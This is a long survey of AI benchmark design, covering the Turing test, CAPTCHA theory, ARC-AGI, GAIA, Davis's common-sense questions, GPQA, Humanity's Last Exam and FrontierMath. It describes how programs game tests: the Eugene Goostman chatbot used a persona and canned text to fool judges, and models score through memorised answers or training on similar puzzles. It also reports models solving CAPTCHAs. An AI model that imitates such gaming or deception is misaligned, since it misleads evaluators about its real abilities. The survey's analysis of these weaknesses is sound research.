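# Design criteria for AI benchmarks: easy for humans, hard for machines, cheap to score and resistant to gaming

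## The four requirements and where they come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The tasks may be mathematics problems, photographs to label, bugs to fix in a program or errands to run in a web browser. To run a benchmark, a developer connects a model to a harness, which is software that passes in each task, stores information the model needs between steps, gives it tools and returns its answers for scoring. The result is usually a single percentage. Companies publish it when they release a model, and outsiders read it as a sign of how fast the field is moving.

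Benchmark designers have repeatedly asked for the same four properties: the tasks should be easy for people, they should be hard for current machines, a program should be able to score the answers, and a system should not be able to reach a high score without the ability the test is meant to measure. Several well-known tests follow this list closely, including the Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to), ARC-AGI (puzzles on coloured grids) and GAIA (practical questions for AI assistants).

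If ordinary people can easily solve a task, then it has an answer, its instructions make sense, and it requires no rare knowledge, so a machine's failure cannot be due to a few missing specialist facts. Designers check this with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Naming the group matters because graduate students and passers-by in a shopping centre may score very differently.

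A benchmark needs to be hard for machines so that it leaves room to measure progress. Once the leading systems all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. A difference between 98% and 99% may come only from a few questions whose official answers are wrong. A benchmark can also be too hard, because a test on which every system scores zero can't rank them.

Automatic scoring makes results cheap to produce, repeatable and comparable. In the simplest case, a program compares each response with an answer key, the stored list of correct answers. The same response always gets the same mark, so even laboratories that have never been in contact can compare their results.

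A benchmark has to resist gaming for its score to measure the intended ability. Suppose the correct option in a multiple-choice reading test is nearly always the longest one. People will find the test easy and marking will cost nothing, but a program can do very well by picking the longest option, so its score will not show how well it reads.

### The Turing test as a measuring instrument

The best-known test of machine intelligence predates these four requirements and does badly on two of them, cheap scoring and resistance to gaming. In the game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer. Both try to pass for the person, and the judge has to work out which is which. Passing is easy enough for people, and for decades it was very hard for machines. But the scoring depends on human judges, who cost money, differ in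 skill and can be tricked.

A contest at the Royal Society in London in June 2014 showed all of this. The University of Reading organised it, and its announcement, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), describes thirty judges, five programs and 300 five-minute conversations, with each judge talking to a program and a hidden person at the same time. One program, Eugene Goostman, convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. The organisers had set the pass mark at "more than 30%" and declared that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

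The organisers based the pass mark on their own reading of Turing. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out (Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*), Turing had predicted that programs would fool people about 30% of the time by the year 2000, but he never made that figure the condition for passing. The program fooled ten of thirty judges; with nine, it would have scored exactly 30% and missed the mark. Ten successes in thirty trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 51%, at 95% confidence, and the organisers would have needed some 120 judges to halve that uncertainty. The result also cannot be compared with earlier ones, such as that of the chatbot PC Therapist, which fooled five judges out of ten in 1991, because the contests had different judges and no common scale.

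How the program won matters more than its margin. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine, writing in a foreign language. Vladimir Veselov, who led the work, explained in the University of Reading announcement that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything. The persona made the program's failures look like those of a real boy, since a judge could attribute a missed point to his age and a garbled sentence to his poor English. Slate (2014) described another technique, in which the program picked out a few of the judge's words for context and then used up the five minutes with prefabricated text, so that it had to respond to as little as possible. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) traced these methods to Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that reacted to keywords and repeated the user's statements with simple substitutions.

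None of this works against a determined questioner. Aaronson tried a public version of the program, possibly older than the one in the contest, and asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. The program replied that it could not make a choice right now and that it had forgotten to ask where he was from. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it said "something between 2 and 4", and it gave the same sentence, word for word, for an ant. Aaronson quotes Veselov as saying that the conditions of the contest "made it simpler" and that there had been no scientific breakthrough. If a score depends on whether the judges think to ask such questions, it measures the judges at least as much as the machine.

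### The CAPTCHA: a computer as judge

One solution is to remove the human judge. This idea came from computer security and was more than ten years old by 2014. In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. The website needed a quick way to tell people from programs, and having a human judge check every vote was impractical.

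Most people know the CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") as the distorted word they have to type before a website lets them register. Von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004), in *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*, defined it more generally as any test that a program can generate and grade, that most people can pass and that current programs cannot. They noted the paradox that the program generates and grades a test it would fail itself. This is possible because making such a puzzle is much easier than solving it. For example, a program that starts with the word "house" and distorts the letters already has the answer.

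The search engine AltaVista was already using an automated test of this sort against automatic registrations before the formal theory existed, and the cryptographer Moni Naor had described some of the main ideas in an unpublished manuscript. In 2003, *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, formally defined what such a test has to satisfy. Its definitions build on each other and cover most of the four requirements.

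A test is a program V that exchanges messages with a test-taker and always ends in "accept" or "reject". The test-taker's *success* is the probability that V accepts, averaged over the random choices of both V and the test-taker.

A test counts as easy for humans, or (α, β)-human executable, if at least a share α of the population has a success rate greater than β. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, at least 95 people in 100 must pass more than nine times out of ten. Von Ahn and colleagues stressed that such a claim cannot be proved mathematically and has to be established by testing people. The results may depend on the participants' native language or on whether they are colour-blind.

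Difficulty for machines is harder to establish. On a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program, so no one can prove that no program can pass a test that people pass. The paper therefore uses an approach from cryptography. Cryptographers cannot prove that their codes are safe either, so they assume that some problem is hard, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and show that anyone who breaks the code must have solved that problem. For CAPTCHAs, the assumption concerns an AI problem, which consists of a set of instances, a probability distribution that fixes how often each one comes up, and a function that gives the right answers. For example, the instances can be images of distorted words, with the words as answers. Some share of people must be able to solve the problem. It is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program answers correctly with probability at least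 δ within time τ, and if the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.

The last definition combines the earlier ones. A test V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and there is a hard AI problem such that any program that passes V with a success rate above η can be used as a component of another program that solves the problem. Computer scientists call this a reduction. It means that even a program that scores above η by a trick can be used to solve the hard problem.

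One of the paper's own constructions, MATCHA, shows how a reduction works. The verifier shows an undistorted image and a distorted one, and the test-taker has to say whether they come from the same original. Now suppose that someone has a program B that is good at this, and wants to undo distortions. They take a distorted image, pair it with each of the n originals in the collection, ask B about every pair, and choose at random among the originals for which B answered "same". If B passes the test with success η, this procedure finds the right original with probability at least

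η / (1 + 2n(1 − η)).

For a collection of 1,000 images and a B that passes 99% of the time, the formula guarantees a success rate of about 4.7%, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess. If B passes 99.9% of the time, the guaranteed rate rises to a third. The guarantee is only meaningful for high scores. At 50% it is lower than the rate for a blind guess, which is appropriate because a program that always answers "same" passes MATCHA half the time.

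### Public code and repeated trials

The "P" in CAPTCHA stands for "public", which means that an attacker may know all of the test's code and data. Only the random numbers that the verifier draws for each new puzzle stay hidden. This requirement is stricter than what most benchmarks meet. Von Ahn and colleagues gave the example of a test that uses a large secret book and requires people to judge whether a given paragraph makes sense. Such a test might well separate people from machines, but it would not count as a CAPTCHA, because anyone who got hold of the book could pass without improving AI.

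A simpler case is PIX, a program that shows six pictures of the same kind of object and asks what they are. Von Ahn and colleagues explained that the plain version fails because the rules make its answer key, a database of labelled pictures, public. A program can therefore look up the pictures and read off the label. They fixed this by randomly distorting each picture before showing it, so that a simple search no longer finds a match. A benchmark with a fixed set of questions has no such protection once its answer key leaks.

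The theory also covers tests that only weakly separate people from machines. A website can repeat the test with fresh puzzles and accept only those who pass often enough. If people succeed nine times in ten and the best program once in ten, requiring at least three passes out of five lets through about 99% of the people and fewer than 1% of the program's attempts. Enough repetitions will turn any real gap, however small, into a large one, but people lose patience with long tests. A benchmark with hundreds of questions widens the gap in the same way. Free retries have the opposite effect. *COGNITION* (2025) estimated that once a model solves a type of CAPTCHA more than 40% of the time on the first try, its chance of passing within three tries quickly rises above 80%.

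### Why either outcome was supposed to be useful

Von Ahn and colleagues concluded from the reduction that CAPTCHAs create a "win-win situation". Either a CAPTCHA stays unbroken and websites can use it to tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem, possibly a spammer whom researchers didn't have to pay. An early example was a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik that passed the distorted-word test then in use at Yahoo more than 80% of the time. Mori and Malik regarded their algorithm as significant progress in reading text generally.

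The argument is good, but it depends on the reduction, and the Yahoo test had none. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged in their 2003 paper that nobody had proved that a program which could pass the test could also read text under other kinds of distortion. Mori and Malik could have found a weakness peculiar to Yahoo's images, which would have made the second "win" much smaller. Von Ahn and colleagues could only urge researchers to look for solutions that generalise. Most benchmarks, like the Yahoo test, lack such a proof, so their designers can only hope that the easiest way to get a high score is to use the ability being tested.

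A CAPTCHA also differs from a benchmark in how long it must stay hard. By definition, the problem only has to be hard for *current* programs, and the paper acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. This is acceptable for a website, which needs the test to hold for the few minutes it takes somebody to register and can switch to a new puzzle when the old one is broken. Researchers who want to track progress over several years need a test that stays hard for longer. They also need a graded scale, whereas a CAPTCHA gives only "accept" or "reject".

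### CAPTCHAs against current AI

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 leading models solved 80 to 100% of the familiar picture and logic puzzles they were given, but that the best model passed only 5.9% of a new set designed to stop such systems. Reports from September 2026 were mixed. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the security writer Schneier (2026) described an Anthropic model that couldn't settle on an answer to an odd-one-out puzzle before the puzzle expired. In *« I'm Not a Robot »*, Lausson (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of a browser game made of CAPTCHAs.

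People scored 98.8% on the new puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average. Part of the gap between people and models comes from selection. Liu and colleagues kept a type of puzzle only if people solved more than 90% of a small sample and Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30%. This filter enforces the first two requirements, and it guarantees a poor result for Gemini 3 Flash at least. But the other models also did badly, including some not used in the filtering, so selection against one model is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The harness made some difference. On the same 135 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 solved none with one harness, two with another and six with a third.

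Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, is saturated. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. Four models transcribed every distorted word correctly, and a fifth scored 97.75%. On a task that required clicking icons in a given order, the best model scored only 55.5%. Results also depended on the scoring rule. On eight of the ten types, Song and colleagues also checked how the model reached its answer, including whether its clicks and drags looked plausible. With this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 23.8%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from 71.3% to 45%. Some of the drop must come from implausible mouse movements, which can justify a website turning a visitor away but are a poor measure of whether the visitor could solve the puzzle.

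## The case for tasks that ordinary people find easy

Researchers who build benchmarks from easy tasks hope to learn about intelligence, whereas website owners only need a CAPTCHA to keep programs out. These researchers think a puzzle that almost anyone can solve but a leading AI system can't is more informative than a difficult exam that the system passes. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made the fullest argument for this view.

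### Skill can be bought

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to the way AI researchers had long measured progress. They picked a task that takes intelligence in people, such as chess, and built a machine to do it better. In the 1970s, many researchers thought chess required the whole range of rational human thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor what researchers had learned by building it was useful beyond similar board games.

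We can reasonably infer a person's intelligence from their skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays well must have learned it, using a general ability that they could have applied to many other things. A machine's developers can instead build the knowledge in, as Deep Blue's did, or give the machine so much practice that hardly any situation is new to it. Chollet describes both as "buying" performance.

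His simplest example is a lookup table for a video game. The developers record a vast number of situations, each with a good move. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar one on record and repeats its move. With enough records, it will do well at any game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it can handle anything new only by looking for the nearest match.

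Chollet saw the same pattern in OpenAI Five, a system that played the team battle game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. It also played a restricted version of the game, with only 16 of the more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first try.

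Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In outline, each task contributes to a system's intelligence in proportion to

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Priors are the information it has about the task at the start, and experience is the information it receives during practice. Generalization difficulty is high if the simplest program that handles the practice situations would fail the test. The lookup table scores low because its enormous experience makes the fraction's denominator large, and the test resembles the practice so closely that the numerator is near zero.

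In practice, nobody can add up everything that a person or a neural network knows beforehand, so Chollet's solution was to design the test to hold this knowledge roughly constant. The tasks should be new to the system and its developers, come with only a few examples, and need only knowledge that every test-taker has. It matters that people find the tasks easy because if an untrained person can work out a rule from three examples, then those examples and common knowledge are enough to find it. A machine that has the same knowledge and examples but fails must be making poorer use of them.

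Chollet argues that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense. He compares it to physical fitness: a fit person can run, swim and climb, but no human body can cope with the surface of Venus. Human minds are specialised too. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules at finding the longest one. The designer of any test therefore has to choose a range of tasks, and Chollet chose the range that people can handle and care about.

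### Core knowledge and the grid puzzles

To decide what every test-taker can be expected to know, Chollet turned to developmental psychology. According to the theory of Core Knowledge, people are born with four sets of assumptions about the world:

- **Objects.** Things hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents.** Some things have goals and pursue them efficiently.
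- **Numbers.** Small quantities can be larger, smaller or equal, and it is possible to add and subtract them.
- **Space.** Things have distances and directions, and one thing can be inside or outside another.

The tasks may use only these assumptions, not anything that people learn later. This rules out language, symbols such as arrows, concepts such as "cat", and games such as chess that some people have practised. Chollet conceded that psychologists had not settled exactly what is innate, and that his tasks might not capture it correctly.

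He called his benchmark the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It is now called ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence", roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to construct the output grid, including its height and width. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. The test-taker has three attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. A program can mark each answer by comparing it with the correct grid cell by cell.

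In one of Chollet's tasks, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. In a miniature version, the first input might be a row of seven cells with a red cell in position 1 and a blue cell in position 6. In the output, the red cell is in position 5. This fits the rule "red moves until it touches blue", but also "red moves four cells to the right". The second input is a column of seven cells, with red in the sixth cell from the top and blue in the third. In the output, red has moved up to the fourth cell, which rules out "red moves four cells to the right". The test input is a row of nine cells with a blue cell in position 2 and a red bar covering positions 8 and 9. The correct output has the bar in positions 3 and 4 and the blue cell still in position 2.

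Neither example contains a bar or a movement to the left, but people can still solve the puzzle because they see the coloured patches as objects that can slide and bump into each other. Other tasks involve completing a symmetrical pattern, cleaning random specks from a picture or picking out the shape that appears most often. Every task has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one does not solve the next. A few example pairs are also too little data for ordinary statistical learning.

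Brute force could nevertheless solve some of the puzzles. In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. The second version, released in March 2025, was meant to have fewer tasks that near-trivial methods can solve. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept the grids and the restriction to core knowledge, and made "easy for humans, hard for AI" an explicit guideline. The new tasks need longer reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or work out from the examples what a shape in the grid stands for.

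Later tasks in the ARC-AGI series also take people longer. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the average time rose from about 30 seconds per task to about 300. Ordinary people can still concentrate for five minutes, but a task that takes that long is harder to call easy.

### Games without instructions

The grid puzzles give the solver all the relevant information and make it clear what to produce. The third version, released in March 2026, does neither. It consists of small computer games that the player has never seen. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. In a short prompt, a model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with its next action.

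A player might press a key, see a block shift, press another and see nothing happen. The first level of each game is easy so that a few such trials are enough to learn the controls. Later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. Nothing changes on the screen between moves, so quick reactions are no advantage.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the games test four abilities. The player has to explore, which means acting to find things out, and model how the game works in order to predict what will happen next. The player also has to set a goal by recognising which situations are worth reaching, then plan a route there and correct it when something unexpected happens. The older puzzles mainly tested modelling.

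The rules on prior knowledge remain strict. The games may use intuitive physics such as gravity and bouncing, but no letters, numerals, recognisable pictures of things like keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". The public sees only a four-character code for each game, because a proper name might give away what it is about. To ensure novelty, the designers consider two games too similar if a single program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

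The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so trying everything blindly lowers it. This is closer to Chollet's definition than the grid puzzles were. In 2019 he had already listed ARC's all-or-nothing marking as a weakness and suggested letting test-takers request new examples and measuring how much feedback they needed.

But the number of actions measures only what a system learns during the game, not what it learned in training, which is the larger part of the denominator in Chollet's formula. The foundation believes that leading models have, by accident or design, trained on enormous numbers of puzzles resembling the first two versions. If so, developers have used training data to raise scores on a test that Chollet designed to prevent this. Financial cost is no substitute for the missing quantity either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey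 of work on the benchmark, found efficiency gaps of more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy, and cited this in support of Chollet's framework. But his formula counts information, and he treated the efficient use of computing power as a separate matter.

### GAIA: errands with short answers

A benchmark can also rely on language and culture and still be easy for people. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a set of 466 questions for AI assistants, requires the test-taker to read English, search the web and open a spreadsheet. It was a response to a trend towards tests that are ever harder for people. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, while people without specialist training scored 34.5%. Difficulty for people was evidently a poor guide to difficulty for machines. Tasks that are hard for people are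 also harder to mark, since few people can judge a very difficult proof, and judging a whole book takes a long time.

GAIA follows four principles:

1. The questions should be simple in concept, though possibly tedious, and they should come from the real world and challenge current systems.
2. The results should be easy to interpret. A user who could do the task can follow a system's steps and see where it went wrong.
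3. Memorising should not help. The answers should not appear in plain text on the internet, and reaching them should take several steps.
4. The benchmark should be easy to use. Each question has one short, factual answer, which a program can check.

One of the simplest questions asks how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, which ran from January to May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) website. The person who wrote it took eight steps: search for the NIH, open its site, search there for the bacterium and acne, restrict the results to clinical trials, open the right trial, check its dates, switch to the table view, and scroll to the enrolment figure. The answer is 90, and finding it took eight minutes. The task requires no medical knowledge, but every step must be right, because a system that opens the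 wrong trial will report the wrong number.

Mialon and colleagues compared this design to proof of work, an idea from computer security. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, the cryptographer who also anticipated the CAPTCHA, proposed it in the early 1990s as a defence against junk mail. Before a message goes through, the sender's computer has to solve a laborious puzzle whose answer is quick to check. In a common version, the computer looks for a number that a fixed formula turns into a string starting with twenty binary zeros. This takes about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check the result with a single calculation. The extra computation is barely noticeable for one message but adds up for someone sending millions. Similarly, a GAIA question takes minutes of searching and reading, but a program can instantly check an answer such as "90".

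The analogy is limited because proof of work has no known shortcut, so a correct solution shows that somebody did the work, whereas a correct GAIA answer shows this only if the system could not have found the answer another way. Mialon and colleagues checked for one shortcut by typing the questions into a search engine and looking for the answers on the first page of results. This worked for 7.4% of the simplest questions and none of the others. But without web access, GPT-4 answered some questions that people had needed the web for, mostly because it had memorised the necessary information. Only the final answer is scored, so a system that takes a shortcut gets the same credit as one that does the work.

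The gap between people and machines was very wide at first. In 2023, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The plugins were add-ons for tasks such as browsing, reading files and running code. The researchers chose them by hand for each question, so the system had some human help. Mialon and colleagues had sorted the questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools needed:

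| Level | People | GPT-4 with plugins | Average time for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | 30.3% | 6.8 minutes |
| 2 | 91.8% | 9.7% | 10.5 minutes |
| 3 | 87.3% | 0% | 17.7 minutes |

People did only slightly worse on the long tasks than on the short ones, but the machine's score fell sharply. One would expect this from a system that often gets individual steps wrong. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete three steps in a row about half the time, but ten steps only about 11% of the time.

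### Science questions too obvious to ask

The computer scientist Ernest Davis reached a similar view, before either benchmark existed, by looking at school exams, which several research groups had proposed as goals for AI. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, Davis (2014) pointed out that examiners leave out whatever every pupil already knows, because such questions don't help rank pupils. No exam checks whether pupils realise that a watermelon won't fit into a sandwich bag. Mastery of the hard material is good evidence that a pupil knows the basics, but a program might handle the equations of general relativity without understanding how things work in a kitchen.

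A year later Davis (2015), in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, gave practical advice on filling this gap. He first listed three kinds of question to avoid because computers could already answer them easily. A web search could answer questions about terminology, such as the word for the movement of soil by wind or water. Programs also had huge catalogues of categories, so they could probably work out which organ a squirrel lacks. And they were good at exact calculation, such as finding the current through a resistor from a standard formula.

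For questions at the level of a ten-year-old, he recommended eight kinds that programs of the time were likely to get wrong:

| What the question involves | Example, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Time | Sally's cow died yesterday. When will it be alive again? |
| Sequences of unknown length | Mary has a canary. Did it have ancestors living in 1750? |
| Impossible or pointless situations | Can you fold a watermelon? |
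| Causes | You tear a page out of one of two similar books. What happens to the other? |
| Places | Ed's mother was in Los Angeles and his father in Boston when he was born. Where was he born? |
| Combining facts | Some bleach got into George's milk. Can he drink it if he avoids swallowing the bleach? |
| The human body | Can you see your own hand behind your head? |
| Sets of objects | Joe shakes a closed jar with peanuts inside. Where are the peanuts afterwards? |

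Most of these questions work because people rarely write the answers down. A program that depends on text from the web will find plenty about the lifespan of cows, but little about whether dead cows come back to life. Davis also warned that if every strange scenario in the test were impossible, a program could answer "impossible" each time, so he included scenarios that are just as odd but possible, such as putting a tomato on top of a watermelon. In another version of the peanut question, the peanuts start on the table outside the jar.

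For secondary-school level, Davis suggested three settings in which formal science meets everyday experience. The first was the laboratory. One question was what would change in an experiment that collects oxygen if all the glassware were stainless steel. The chemistry would be the same, but the experimenter couldn't see the gas to measure it. The second was simple astronomy, with questions such as whether a solar eclipse can come one day before a lunar eclipse. It can't, because the moon needs about two weeks to get to the other side of the earth. The third was everyday physics, with questions such as whether a sealed barrel gets lighter when the water inside evaporates. Davis was less sure that people would find these questions easy, though he thought pupils who had taken physics should.

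Davis also answered the objection that nobody needs a computer to do what people already do effortlessly. For sixty years, people had supplied the common sense while computers did the calculating, and he argued that this division of labour limits science software. A program that plans an experiment or controls a laboratory robot has to know that liquid runs out of an upturned test tube, even though this isn't in the textbook.

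### What follows while such tasks exist

Supporters of easy tasks reason that if an untrained person can do something and a machine can't, the machine lacks some ability that people have, however well it does on exams. Davis wrote that a scientific AI system that failed his questions would be "built on sand", no matter how large its knowledge base was. Mialon and colleagues argued that general intelligence in machines depends on matching the average person's robustness on simple questions.

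In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 achieved a high score on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that this did not make o3 an AGI, because the model still failed some very easy tasks. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI.

A machine's failure on one easy task is enough to show that something is missing. A perfect score on one benchmark doesn't undermine this criterion, because machines may still fail other easy tasks, which designers then have to find. By 2026, models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1, and its designers had moved on to new versions (*PotARCin*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current systems and human-level AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can,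 as efficiently as a person can.

The weak point is that the search has no clear end, because designers who stop finding such tasks may have exhausted them or may only have run out of ideas. A failure also shows that a machine lacks something without showing what. It may lack reasoning, but it may instead lack eyesight or a body, which is why Davis remarked that people have an unfair advantage on questions about their bodies. He tried to write questions that were difficult because they required common sense, not because they used complicated language or pictures, and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 made their games turn-based for a similar reason. The more of these other explanations designers can rule out, the more they can learn about intelligence from a failure.

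## The case for expert tasks, unsolved problems and real work

Chollet, Davis and the GAIA team favor tasks that are easy for humans but that machines still fail. Many other designers think benchmarks should drop the requirement that tasks be easy for humans. Some ask questions that only specialists can answer, some pose unsolved problems, and others copy work that people are paid to do.

### Questions for specialists

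GPQA, short for "graduate-level Google-proof questions and answers", has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and colleagues, who published it in 2023, wanted to study how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Easy questions are useless for this because the supervisor already knows the answers. The researchers needed questions on which an intelligent outsider can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, even with plenty of time and a search engine.

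A specialist who held or was working towards a doctorate wrote each question and its four answer options. A second specialist in the field answered it and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the new version. Three people with similar training in other fields then tried it. They could use any website but no AI assistant, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, while random guessing would get 25%. The best system built on GPT-4 got 39%.

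If independent specialists agree on an answer, the question probably has a correct answer, and if outsiders fail, that answer is hard to find with a web search. A popular subset, GPQA Diamond, contains the 198 questions that both specialists but at most one of the three outsiders answered correctly. GPQA still depends on human baselines, but it uses them to compare specialists with outsiders.

*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, described GPQA as clearly saturated by May 2026, after a long period of use. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy evaluations.

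Humanity's Last Exam applies the same idea on a larger scale. Models were already scoring over 90% on the exam collection MMLU, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents the new test as the last broad academic benchmark with closed questions. The test has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short answer. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed, and the organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, paid for the best questions. According to Scale AI, the top 50 earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

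The organisers also used AI models to filter the questions. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models, and it went to human reviewers only if the models failed. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 got through, and the reviewers cut these down further. The first scores were therefore bound to be low. The best score in the original paper was 8%, which reflects the filter as well as the difficulty of the subjects.

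Removing the questions that one generation of models can answer does not stop the next generation from answering the rest. In November 2026, 22 months after the paper appeared, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so the two scores are not quite comparable, but most of the test's headroom is clearly gone. Wrong entries in the original answer key also make high scores hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026) has switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October.

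Supporters of expert questions think we can no longer learn much about the best systems from easy ones. Epoch AI acknowledged that in May 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one question from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. But people get the GSM8K question wrong too. On this view, such mistakes resemble human cognitive biases, come from not thinking carefully and are getting harder to find. Supporters also think a system would probably notice them during a longer job, though this is conjecture.

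Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, provide evidence for both sides. They collected 544 elementary prompts on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising. The top five models answered 96 to 98% correctly at the first attempt, so ordinary scores on easy questions hardly separate them. When the models had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and closely related prompts, the average fell to 85.8%. Easy questions can therefore still measure reliability, even where they no longer measure the upper limit of ability.

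Chollet's objection that developers can produce skill by adding training data also applies to expert questions. A question about an obscure fact is hard for people because few have read the book that contains the answer, but a model may have been trained on it. The even split in HLE-Diamond keeps a model that mainly recalls facts from doing well on the whole set.

### Problems that nobody has solved

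Someone has to know the answers to any exam beforehand, so it can only include questions people can already answer, and its answer key can leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* avoids both difficulties. The pilot version, from early 2026, had 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and Epoch AI has since expanded the set to 50.

Mathematicians propose problems from their own research that they would like to see solved. For the pilot, they estimated how many colleagues had seriously attempted each problem (from two to a hundred) and how long the best-placed person would have to work on it full-time to have a 50% chance of solving it. The time estimates ranged from one week to ten years, but the contributors warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

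A program can mark an unsolved problem if, as in proof of work, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. One of the problems asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A grid of order 4 is easy to write down:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | − |
| + | − | + | − |
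| + | − | − | + |

Order 668 was the smallest possible size for which nobody had found a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and -1s in which every two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can check a proposed grid in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows and confirming that each pair agrees in 334 places. To find one by brute force, it would have to search through 2 to the power of 446,224 grids.

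Some problems ask for a method that works for every whole number, and no program can test every case. For these problems, the system has to supply an algorithm, which the verifier runs on large numbers for which no solution is known. Success is strong evidence that the method works in general, though it isn't a proof.

An editorial board of three mathematicians sorts the problems by how much a solution would matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers:

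| Tier | Meaning | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two teams have worked on it | Build a graph that beats a certain bound |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy with it as typical output | Construct a family of surfaces with ever more singular points |
| Major advance | People across a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | Find a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of the group M23 |
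| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians would want to know | Decide whether changing one crossing can untie a knot |

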